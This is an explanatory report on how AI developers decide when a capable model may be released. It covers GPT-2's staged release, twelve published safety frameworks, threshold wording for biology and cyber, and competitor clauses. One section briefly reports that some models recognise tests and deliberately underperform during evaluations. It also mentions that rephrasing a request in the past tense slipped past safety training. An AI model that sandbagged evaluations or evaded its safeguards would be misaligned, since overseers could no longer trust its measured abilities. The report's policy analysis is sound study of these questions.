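# Do AI developers and commentators agree on when a capable model may be released, and does agreement show they are right?

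## The release decision and what a capability gate is

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training on large amounts of data. When training ends, the developer has to decide who may use the model and on what terms. It can keep the model for its own staff, give access to a few chosen partners, sell access to anyone with an account, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The choice matters because the abilities that make a model useful in software or biology would often help an attacker too.

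Since late 2023, many developers have adopted rules under which they test a model for dangerous abilities before release and, if it reaches a stated level, add protections or hold it back. A release gate is a rule that allows a model's release only if stated conditions are met. A capability threshold is the described level of dangerous ability that calls for safeguards or stops the release. A developer publishes its thresholds, tests, safeguards and decision process in a safety framework. More than a dozen developers had one by June 2025, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

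The decision is hard because some releases cannot be undone, and nobody knows everything a model can do on the day it is released. Either problem alone would be manageable. A developer that knew exactly what its model could do would understand the consequences of releasing it permanently, and one that could recall its model could watch what happened after release and withdraw it if necessary.

### From internal use to published weights

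The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and use without restriction. Fewer levels are enough to discuss what a developer can undo.

| Kind of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | Restrict the model, or switch it off |
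| Selected partners | Users it has vetted | Watch use, change filters, end access |
| Public app or API (a connection through which other software sends requests) | Anyone with an account | The same, across far more users |
| Hosted fine-tuning (further training on a customer's examples) | Customers who adapt the model on the developer's servers | The same, for every adapted version |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Publish a new version, ask websites to remove copies |

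Developers have begun to treat internal use as a form of release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research in isolated computing environments, practical use by employees, and release to outsiders, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI tightened its controls on the research stage after an incident in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, described worries inside both companies. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* (2026). A developer can also recall an internal model only while its weights stay on the developer's machines, because a thief who copied them would have much the same thing as a published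 model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

A developer that releases a model through an API keeps the weights and answers users' requests. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists what the developer can still do after release: update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use, or shut the system down. These measures affect only future requests. Closing the API does not delete working attack code that a user has already obtained, or secure a network that the user has already broken into. The developer can therefore withdraw access but cannot undo harm already done, although it can limit how long the harm continues if somebody notices it.

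Publishing the weights removes that limit. Anyone who downloads them has a complete working copy that runs on their own hardware, with no further contact with the developer. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Users can also remove the filtering code or train the model to stop refusing. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in guidance covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance. Some open-weight models come with license conditions, but these don't stop people who are willing to break them.

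Even when publishing a model's weights is dangerous, there are good reasons to do it. Researchers who don't have the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to build a leading model can study a published one and look for its flaws. Hospitals and law firms can run it without sending confidential records to another company, and speakers of languages that commercial products support poorly can adapt it.

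The order of the steps also matters, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are public. For this reason, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes widening access in stages, through a monitored API, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. At each stage, the company, which publishes the weights of its Inkling models, would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model too risky to publish today may become less risky once defenders have patched their systems. Inc. Russia describes a December 2026 policy under which the Chinese developer DeepSeek assesses publication of a model's weights separately from access through its website and API, so it can still sell access to a model whose weights it decides not to publish.

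### Why capability is unknown at release

Developers learn what a model can do by testing it. Zhang names three main methods for misuse risks: automated assessments; red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behavior out of the model; and uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. Together, these tests sample a small part of what users will try. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which just putting a harmful request into the past tense got around a model's safety training. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have performed below their ability during evaluations.

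Tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. A multiple-choice test, for instance, can overstate the ability of a model that has found a shortcut to the answers. For dangerous abilities, the worrying error is failing to detect one. Completing a harmful task in a test shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been tested badly. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month, Zhang notes, Anthropic acknowledged that after extensive evaluation it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction.

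Elicitation is the effort to bring out everything a model can do, so that a test does not understate its abilities. It includes better instructions, software tools, more attempts, and sometimes further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) gathers the evidence that it matters. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, observed that models that fail on a bare question often succeed with better prompting and tools. METR, another evaluator, found that on certain tasks requiring a model to act over many steps, the elicitation method affected results much more than the model version did. On such tasks, a developer with a weak testing setup could underrate its model by more than a generation.

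Further training raises a separate difficulty because it can either make more reliable what a model could already produce or extend what it can produce. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls the first elicitation and the second creation. A higher score after fine-tuning does not by itself show which has happened. The developer of a hosted model controls any further training and can test again before allowing it. A developer that publishes a model's weights has to allow for both elicitation and creation by strangers, using tools that may not exist yet.

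Some developers try to anticipate this. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Inkling before release to find its worst-case abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework whose developer prepares the tested version with the tools an attacker might use. The framework also considers that automated AI research could bring unexpected improvements. The assessment commends this and calls for more detail, particularly on reasoning models, whose performance often rises when users use more computing power on each answer.

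### A gate in six parts

A release gate has to specify what harm the developer fears, how much ability is too much, how to measure that ability, what protections to add, who decides, and when exceptions are allowed. An invented example can show how these fit together. A developer wants to publish the weights of its model, Larch.

A capability gate starts with a description of the threat. Larch's developer describes a small criminal group that wants to shut down a water utility. Its members are competent programmers with no experience of industrial systems, and they have $20,000 and six months. The description needs this much detail because a model may help a novice a great deal and a state agency not at all. Zhang argues that developers too often describe the attacker vaguely, and proposes specifying six attributes before any test: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational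 capacity, infrastructure, money and time.

The developer then sets the threshold at the point where Larch would raise such a group's success rate, in an attack on a replica of a utility's network, by 20 percentage points over its rate with 2023 tools. Actual thresholds are rarely this exact. The Forum's report describes risk estimates for frontier AI as more qualitative than those in fields such as nuclear engineering, which have records of past failures.

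For the test, the developer trains the refusals out of a copy of Larch, connects it to hacking tools and recruits 40 programmers. Four of the 20 who use only 2023 tools break in, compared with nine of the 20 who also have Larch. The success rate rises from 20 to 45 percent, and that 25-point difference is above the threshold. But the trial is small, and a gap at least this wide in Larch's favor would turn up about one time in eleven even if the model gave no help, so the developer needs a rule for doubtful results as well as clear ones.

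The Forum's report describes two thresholds in sequence. The first is an ability that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards, and the second is whether the risk is acceptable once the safeguards are in place. After Larch crosses the first, its developer adds filters, monitoring and identity checks to the hosted version, repeats the trial, and finds that almost no one gets useful help. The risk of an API release is now acceptable, but the risk of publishing the weights is not, because all three protections run on the developer's servers. Leaving harmful material out of the training data might still protect a model after its weights are published. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defenses added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. It is too late to do this for Larch, which has already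 been trained.

Someone then has to rule on the result. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review such determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. At Larch's developer, the chief executive decides on the advice of a safety team. Nothing requires the two companies to give a lost quarter's revenue the same weight. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable.

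The last part is the exceptions. One example is a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival publishes a similar model with no protections. OpenAI's framework had one in 2025, which required the company to confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. If a rival published such a model a week before the decision on Larch, a competitor clause might allow Larch to be released even though Larch itself had not changed.

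### Uplift and marginal risk

The 25 points in the Larch trial measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with the tools the person already has. Estimating risk, or the expected amount of damage, would also require knowing how many such groups exist, how many of them would attempt an attack, and how much damage a successful one would do, none of which the trial measured.

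Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds compared with a stated baseline, so the choice of baseline can decide whether a model may be released. Suppose that, in the same trial, eight of 20 programmers would have succeeded with the rival's model. Larch then adds five percentage points over the rival's model but 25 over the tools of 2023. Two developers could both read these results correctly and both allow an increase of 20 points, yet the one that measures from 2023 must withhold the weights, while the one that measures from whatever is already available may publish them.

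The argument for the moving baseline is that withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is already free to download, and that a developer held to a fixed standard falls behind rivals who ignore it. Thinking Machines Lab applied this reasoning to Inkling, mainly asking whether the model would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It did not consider that comparison sufficient, and also examined whether Inkling's accessibility and ease of customization could make harmful abilities easier to obtain.

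The Forum's report calls the problem with a moving baseline "risk creep". If five developers in turn each publish a model that adds five points to the one before, the criminal group's success rate climbs from 20 to 45 percent, though each release is well under a 20-point limit. One careless developer can also shift the baseline for everyone else. Bengio and colleagues share the worry about accumulation and add that it is difficult to estimate how a release will change risk. A fixed baseline avoids the creep, but it is hard for one company to keep to alone.

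### Agreement on form, level and decision

Convergence means that different actors arrive at similar rules, and it can concern form, level or decision. Two developers agree on form if both test for dangerous abilities and make safeguards or refusal to release depend on the result. They agree on level if they set the threshold at the same amount of ability, measured from the same baseline. They agree on a decision if, faced with a given model, both would publish it or both would hold it back. Developers can agree in one of these ways without agreeing in the others. The two baselines for Larch are used in gates of the same form but produce opposite decisions. Two developers with different rules might also both keep a model closed, one because it fears misuse and the other because it earns more that way.

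Agreement on the form of a gate would suggest that people who consider how irreversible release is, and how uncertain a model's capabilities are, tend to favor testing first. It would not show that any particular model is safe to publish, since a gate with an absurdly high threshold has the same form as a strict one. Agreement on level would be more informative, because setting a level requires judging how much harm is tolerable and how likely it is. Agreement on decisions is closest to the consequences, but it depends on the tests, and developers who all elicit capabilities poorly in the same way will reach the same wrong conclusion.

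Each kind of agreement also counts for more when the actors chose independently, meaning that one actor's choice was not caused by another's or by a source, interest or error that they share. The origin of the frameworks gives some reason to doubt that they are independent. The Forum's report traces them to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published the first versions and METR published an early primer. Most of the developers that followed had signed the same commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

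## GPT-2 in 2019: a release decision made before there was a template

OpenAI had to decide whether to publish GPT-2, a text generator, without knowing what people would do with it, more than four years before the first safety frameworks appeared. The company had trained the model to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, and it could continue almost any opening a user typed. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, over ten times as many as its predecessor. GPT-2 wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it sometimes made factual errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

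OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It therefore published only a version less than a tenth the size and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many organizations would publish such a model at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

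The announcement does not contain the phrase people remember, "too dangerous to release". The press spread the phrase, and The Next Web still used it in November in its report on the last release, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

### Four releases in nine months

In May, OpenAI turned its decision into a procedure it called staged release. It would publish a family of models from smallest to largest and study the effects after each release. Meanwhile, it shared the two largest versions privately with AI and security researchers.

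| Date in 2019 | Largest version with public weights |
|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters (first reported as 117 million) |
| May | 355 million (first reported as 345 million) |
| August | 774 million (first reported as 762 million) |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how much human effort that took, how soon others might publish something similar, whether anyone was misusing the smaller model, and how much demand there was for good uses. It judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the smaller one but much less risky than the largest. It also noted that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million-parameter one.

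By August, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University had tested whether readers found GPT-2's articles credible. A person first picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist might. In one group, 72 percent of readers found the articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing models, but it published the 774-million-parameter version in the same announcement.

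The Cornell team also scored each size for credibility out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version received 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to publish the largest model. The two findings supported opposite conclusions because OpenAI compared GPT-2 with professional journalism in August and with its own previous release in November. The November comparison is a small example of the moving baseline problem. The 774-million version had scored 0.65 points higher than the one before it, but once OpenAI had published it, the largest version added only 0.19.

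Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested misuse more directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions, and showed that it could generate propaganda for each. OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, might change its release plans, but the Middlebury result did not change them.

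OpenAI's own detector also gave little reassurance. It caught about 95 percent of the largest model's output, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. The gap matters because people write most of the text online. If 10,000 of a million articles came from GPT-2, and the detector mistakenly flagged 5 percent of human writing, it would catch 9,500 machine-written articles and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones.

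By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI could not monitor the published versions and the best available detector could not reliably identify their output. The company partly acknowledged this when it wrote that it could not be aware of every threat.

### Time in place of a threshold

OpenAI had a list of considerations but never stated how much ability would be too much. It could have announced in February that it would withhold any version whose articles more than, say, 70 percent of readers believed. Without such a threshold, the company could treat the Cornell results as a reason for caution at one point and for release later, without breaking any rule. Staged release therefore barely counted as a release gate in the later sense.

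OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large general-purpose models, the company hoped this would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Extra time is useful when nobody knows what to measure, and in 2019 there was no accepted test of how much a text generator would help a disinformation campaign. Releasing a model is permanent, but staging let OpenAI keep back the larger versions if a smaller one caused trouble.

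The weakness of staged release is that a small model may give no warning of what a larger one can do. If only the largest version could write convincing propaganda, months of watching the smallest would not reveal that. The developer must also decide how long to wait between releases. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which compares ways of releasing models, finds no standard interval and notes that substantial research on social effects can take weeks, months or years. A leak may cut that time short. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked them after 12 days.

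OpenAI had chosen its own partners for GPT-2. The 2021 report proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who received early access instead, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

### Other groups with similar models

Several other groups built text generators of about the same size in 2019. They faced nearly the same decision about release, but could look to OpenAI's example.

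Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, presented Grover, a model that writes a news article to fit a given headline. The team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, built it in three sizes that matched GPT-2's, up to 1.5 billion parameters. When Grover rewrote human propaganda, readers' average trust rating rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. But Grover was also the best detector of its own articles. Trained on 5,000 examples, it told them from human news 92 percent of the time, against 73 percent for the best alternative. The researchers thought this was because generators usually leave out the least likely words, and a model of the same kind can best tell which words are missing.

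Rowan Zellers and his team concluded that keeping generators private would leave defenders without their best tool. Even so, they published only the smaller versions of Grover and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that had applied for it. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Zellers wrote that OpenAI's experiment had partly inspired this decision. He thought Grover posed little danger for now, since it needed a lot of human direction and a serious adversary could afford to train something bigger. But he was unhappy with the procedure. Checking every applicant took a long time, and his team had made up the rules alone, so another group with a larger model might choose different ones.

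Others followed OpenAI more closely. Hugging Face declined to publish the large model behind its conversational demo. The startup AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own generator, which it described as the same size as the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. Connor Leahy reported in *Addendum* that he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter replica in about a week on Google's chips. He decided not to release it, partly because of the precedent. A commenter objected that withholding the model was purely symbolic because it performed worse than OpenAI's smallest.

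Two master's students at Brown University took the opposite view and released the weights of their own replica of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how the pair, who had never worked on language models, built it soon after the August release. They adapted Grover's code and used the text encoder that OpenAI had published with its small models, so both groups' partial releases made the replication easier. Google donated the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. The students released the weights because they believed that OpenAI's strategy depended on replication being hard and that they had shown it was not. They also repeated the Grover team's argument about detection. According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, they wanted to show that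 the work did not require an elite laboratory.

In September, Salesforce published every version of CTRL, a generator whose users can choose the style and subject of the text. It had 1.63 billion parameters, the most of any public language model at the time. *CTRL* (2019) appeals to scientific openness and argues from history that self-imposed moratoriums are a poor way to govern technologies with many uses. As precautions, the researchers asked experts at the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits, to review the release, and they worked through scenarios of malicious use. They also attached a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force, and asked users to email them about how they were using the model, though people running a disinformation campaign presumably would not.

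Four groups had models of about 1.5 billion parameters within eight months and made different decisions about releasing them. OpenAI withheld its model and later published it, the Grover team vetted applicants for access, and the Brown students and Salesforce published theirs immediately. All four, however, considered misuse before deciding.

None of the groups chose independently of OpenAI. The Grover and Brown teams discussed its decision openly. Salesforce's researchers cited GPT-2 and the Brown replica, though they did not name OpenAI when they rejected moratoriums. Their source for the danger of misuse was a report that three people credited on the GPT-2 announcement had helped write. Their outside reviewer, the Partnership on AI, was already working with OpenAI on publication norms. OpenAI's single, well-publicized decision had much the same effect as a common framework would have had.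 The clearest example is AI21's choice of size, which matched what others had already published and so adds nothing to the evidence that 345 million parameters was a safe level.

### Was withholding justified?

Critics made two main complaints, that the decision was a publicity stunt and that it was futile. The first had some basis. Zellers pointed out that OpenAI had demonstrated the full model to journalists while researchers working on defenses had only the weaker one. But a decision can attract publicity and still be right, so this complaint does not settle whether to release. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published on fast.ai the day after OpenAI's announcement, made a case for release because its author thought that side had received too little thoughtful attention, but it did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have published the model.

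The second complaint was stronger, and the Brown replication seemed to prove it. Still, many people may be able to copy a model before anyone publishes it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published the largest size. OpenAI took this as a sign that coordination was difficult but possible. Withholding the largest model had kept it from the public for about six months. It is impossible to tell whether the delay prevented any harm, because nobody knows what an immediate release would have done.

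The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on broader grounds. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that research could continue sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they published. This defense does not depend on GPT-2 itself having been dangerous. The engineer Chip Huyen made a similar point at the time, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. She thought staged release was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but might be useful as a precedent.

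In November, OpenAI said it had completed the staged release, even though others had released larger models since August, to give developers of more powerful systems a full test case. A precedent can also do harm if people remember it as a false alarm and dismiss the next warning. The Decoder found that companies mostly tested models, added safeguards and then released them, rather than withholding them, until Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

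### From published weights to an API

OpenAI did not repeat the experiment with its next model. In 2020 it released GPT-3, which was much more capable, through an API and kept the weights private. OpenAI (2024) described this change in a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had asked for views on open weights. OpenAI wrote that the absence of significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish GPT-2 in full. This is tidier than its 2019 explanation, which also relied on the small gain in credibility, the help that publication would give to detection, and the value of a completed test case.

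The absence of misuse also doesn't explain why OpenAI then became less open. In 2020 the company gave two reasons for offering GPT-3 through a paid API. Selling access would help pay for its research, and an API would let it respond when people found harmful uses it had not predicted. Because both reasons favored the same choice, GPT-3 cannot show how much OpenAI would have given up for safety alone. The second reason proved sound when OpenAI and Microsoft later disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which they could not have done if the weights had been public.

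Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, all credited on OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2, left to help found Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic, which published the first safety frameworks in 2023, therefore shared the experience of the GPT-2 decision.

By 2024, OpenAI had a framework that rated risk as low, medium, high or critical, which it had lacked when it released GPT-2. It promised not to deploy a model rated high or critical unless safeguards brought the risk down to medium. But OpenAI wanted developers to make such assessments only for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, so GPT-2, which two students could copy for $50,000, would not have needed one.

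## Twelve published safety frameworks compared

OpenAI released GPT-2 without ever stating when a model would be too capable to release. By December 2025, OpenAI and eleven other companies had published safety frameworks, and most of the frameworks tried to define that limit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluator METR, records which of nine elements each of the twelve frameworks contained.

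| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Accountability (internal or outside oversight) | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
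| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation during tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

All twelve companies describe some kind of oversight, but an overseer has little to enforce if the company has set no threshold. A working release gate needs at least a threshold, a test that doesn't understate the model's ability, and a condition that stops the release. Seven companies have all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. Twenty companies had promised, at the Seoul summit or later, to publish a framework, so the seven that agree on all three elements equal about a third of that number.

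METR counted an element as present if the framework had a passage about it, but the passages differ greatly in how firmly they commit the company. Amazon, OpenAI and Google are all among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment. Amazon promises not to deploy a model over its threshold until it has found adequate safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Google gives examples of when it would consider a risk acceptable, and one example for the security of model weights is a judgment that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. NVIDIA is among the eight with conditions for halting development because of a sentence about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which doesn't specify when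 a pause would be necessary.

The counts also cannot show whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic is one of the seven that promise full elicitation, but it acknowledges in its public log of framework changes (Anthropic, 2026) that some tests in the first year left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. The company thought there was a low risk that it had badly underestimated its models.

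G42, based in Abu Dhabi, relies partly on other companies' tests. If evaluators have found that an outside model is definitely below a threshold, and G42's model scores lower than that model on public benchmarks, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. This saves a smaller developer a lot of work, but G42 inherits any mistake in the original evaluation. Two companies would then be relying on one test when they agree that their models are safe.

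### The wording for biology and cyber

Most of the frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, among other dangers. The table paraphrases the point at which the 2025 texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind first required stronger protections.

| | Anthropic (May 2025) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI |
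| Cyber | No threshold, but a promise to study models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

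Anthropic and OpenAI describe what a person could do with the model, whereas Google describes the damage that would follow. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a known toxin from 2 to 12 percent, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people on average. If ten novices a decade would try, the model adds one expected success and 1,000 expected deaths; if only one would try, it adds 100 expected deaths. Each novice gets the same help in both cases, so Anthropic and OpenAI should reach the same answer. Google's answer could depend on how many people try, which can't be measured by testing the model.

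Google's wording is closer to what a government would care about, but harder to apply. It also requires judging how much harm is "severe", and the threshold itself gives no figure.

The frameworks also use different baselines. OpenAI's baseline is 2021 and Google's is a world without generative AI, both of which are fixed. Amazon's is "other publicly available research or tools", which changes as new research and tools are published. Anthropic's 2025 sentence on biology named no baseline.

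The companies also have different attackers in mind. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of a basic background. Microsoft calls a person with that kind of education "medium-skilled" and sets its High threshold where a model gives such a person meaningful help with a known weapon. The two companies are therefore worried about much the same person, despite the different labels. Google describes its attacker by resources instead of skill. Its threshold might cover a virologist with no money, but OpenAI would not count that person as a novice and deals with experts at its higher, Critical level.

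Small differences in wording can change which models cross a threshold. OpenAI's threshold requires that the novice be able to create the threat, while Anthropic's requires that the person also be able to deploy it. A model that guided a student through making a toxin but couldn't help spread it would cross OpenAI's threshold and might not cross Anthropic's. Amazon's requires that the non-expert be able to produce and deploy the weapon "reliably", which is a higher bar than succeeding once.

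Still, Anthropic and OpenAI have fairly similar thresholds for biology. The frameworks agree much less on cyber. Anthropic said it could not yet say what the threshold or the safeguards should be, partly because defenders might use the same abilities. Meta's threshold is a model that can break into a fully patched corporate network without human help, or find and exploit flaws in popular software that would take an expert team a month or more to find. A model that automated the discovery of useful but easier flaws could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's.

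Magic, a developer of coding models, gives the most specific figures. One of its cyber thresholds is a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert to find a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Another is a substantial chance that an attacker as skilled as a talented computer science undergraduate could break critical infrastructure with three months and $1 million of computing.

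xAI measures something else altogether. It will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. This is a test of refusals, so a model that could design a weapon passes if it usually declines to, and a model that knows almost no biology fails if it attempts every answer. A refusal rate is useful evidence about a hosted chatbot. It is poor evidence about open weights, since users can train the refusals away. On cyber, xAI had no threshold and relied on its models' basic refusals, since outside assessments had placed their offensive ability below a human professional's.

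### SaferAI's scores

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the organization SaferAI assessed how much the same twelve companies had committed to. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

These scores are compatible with METR's high counts because METR gave credit for having a threshold, while SaferAI also looked for reasoning that connects the threshold to a tolerable amount of harm. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a condition anyone could check. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers outside the familiar categories.

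SaferAI scored documents, so a score of 18 percent does not measure how safe a company's models are, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. The scoring also involved subjective judgment, and an airline would not necessarily have scored 100 percent. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Their "peer ceiling" is a fairer comparison because it uses only what AI companies already do. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54 percent, 20 points above Anthropic. That gap suggests that the companies score well on different criteria, and so agree less on the details than their shared headings imply. If they had all copied one template, some more fully than others, the best single framework would score close to the ceiling.

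Governance had the widest gap between the ceiling (75 percent) and the median (20 percent). It covers who makes a decision and who can challenge it, and other industries offer plenty of examples to copy. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. SaferAI found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which is wording a company cannot easily violate.

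### The competitor clause

A company can also keep its threshold and change what happens when a model reaches it. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six companies refer to rivals' models when they assess their own. Some go as far as the competitor clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework.

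| Company | How rivals' models enter the decision (2025 texts) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI | It could adjust safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability and no comparable protection |
| Google DeepMind | It may adjust the security of a model's weights if public models with weaker security have much the same abilities |
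| Meta | It counts a model as critical only if the feared attack would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considers what the model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It looks for material help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and then allow an exception. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare the model with rivals' models as part of the assessment, so a model that only equals a rival's may never reach the threshold. This affects what outsiders find out. OpenAI would have to announce any adjustment, and Anthropic promises to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Meta would have no exception to announce, because the model would not count as critical under Meta's definition.

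The clauses quickly became broader. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. It widened this exception in October 2024. The other five companies introduced theirs between February and April 2025. Google initially tied adoption of its own protocols to whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept the narrower provision about security.

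Of the six, only Anthropic and OpenAI explain their clauses in any detail. Anthropic argues that lowering its own safeguards would add little risk if another developer is already creating the danger. OpenAI argues that such a rival limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Google makes the related point that some protections do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable.

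However, a company that relies on this argument must correctly judge that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. If it got each judgment right four times in five, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time.

Judging what a rival's model can do is hard because companies struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold, despite having complete access to it. Judging a rival's safeguards may be harder still, because companies keep some of them secret and an outsider who tries the model sees only what the safeguards let through. Competitive pressure makes companies more likely to overrate a rival's model or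 underrate its safeguards, since either error permits them to spend less on their own safeguards.

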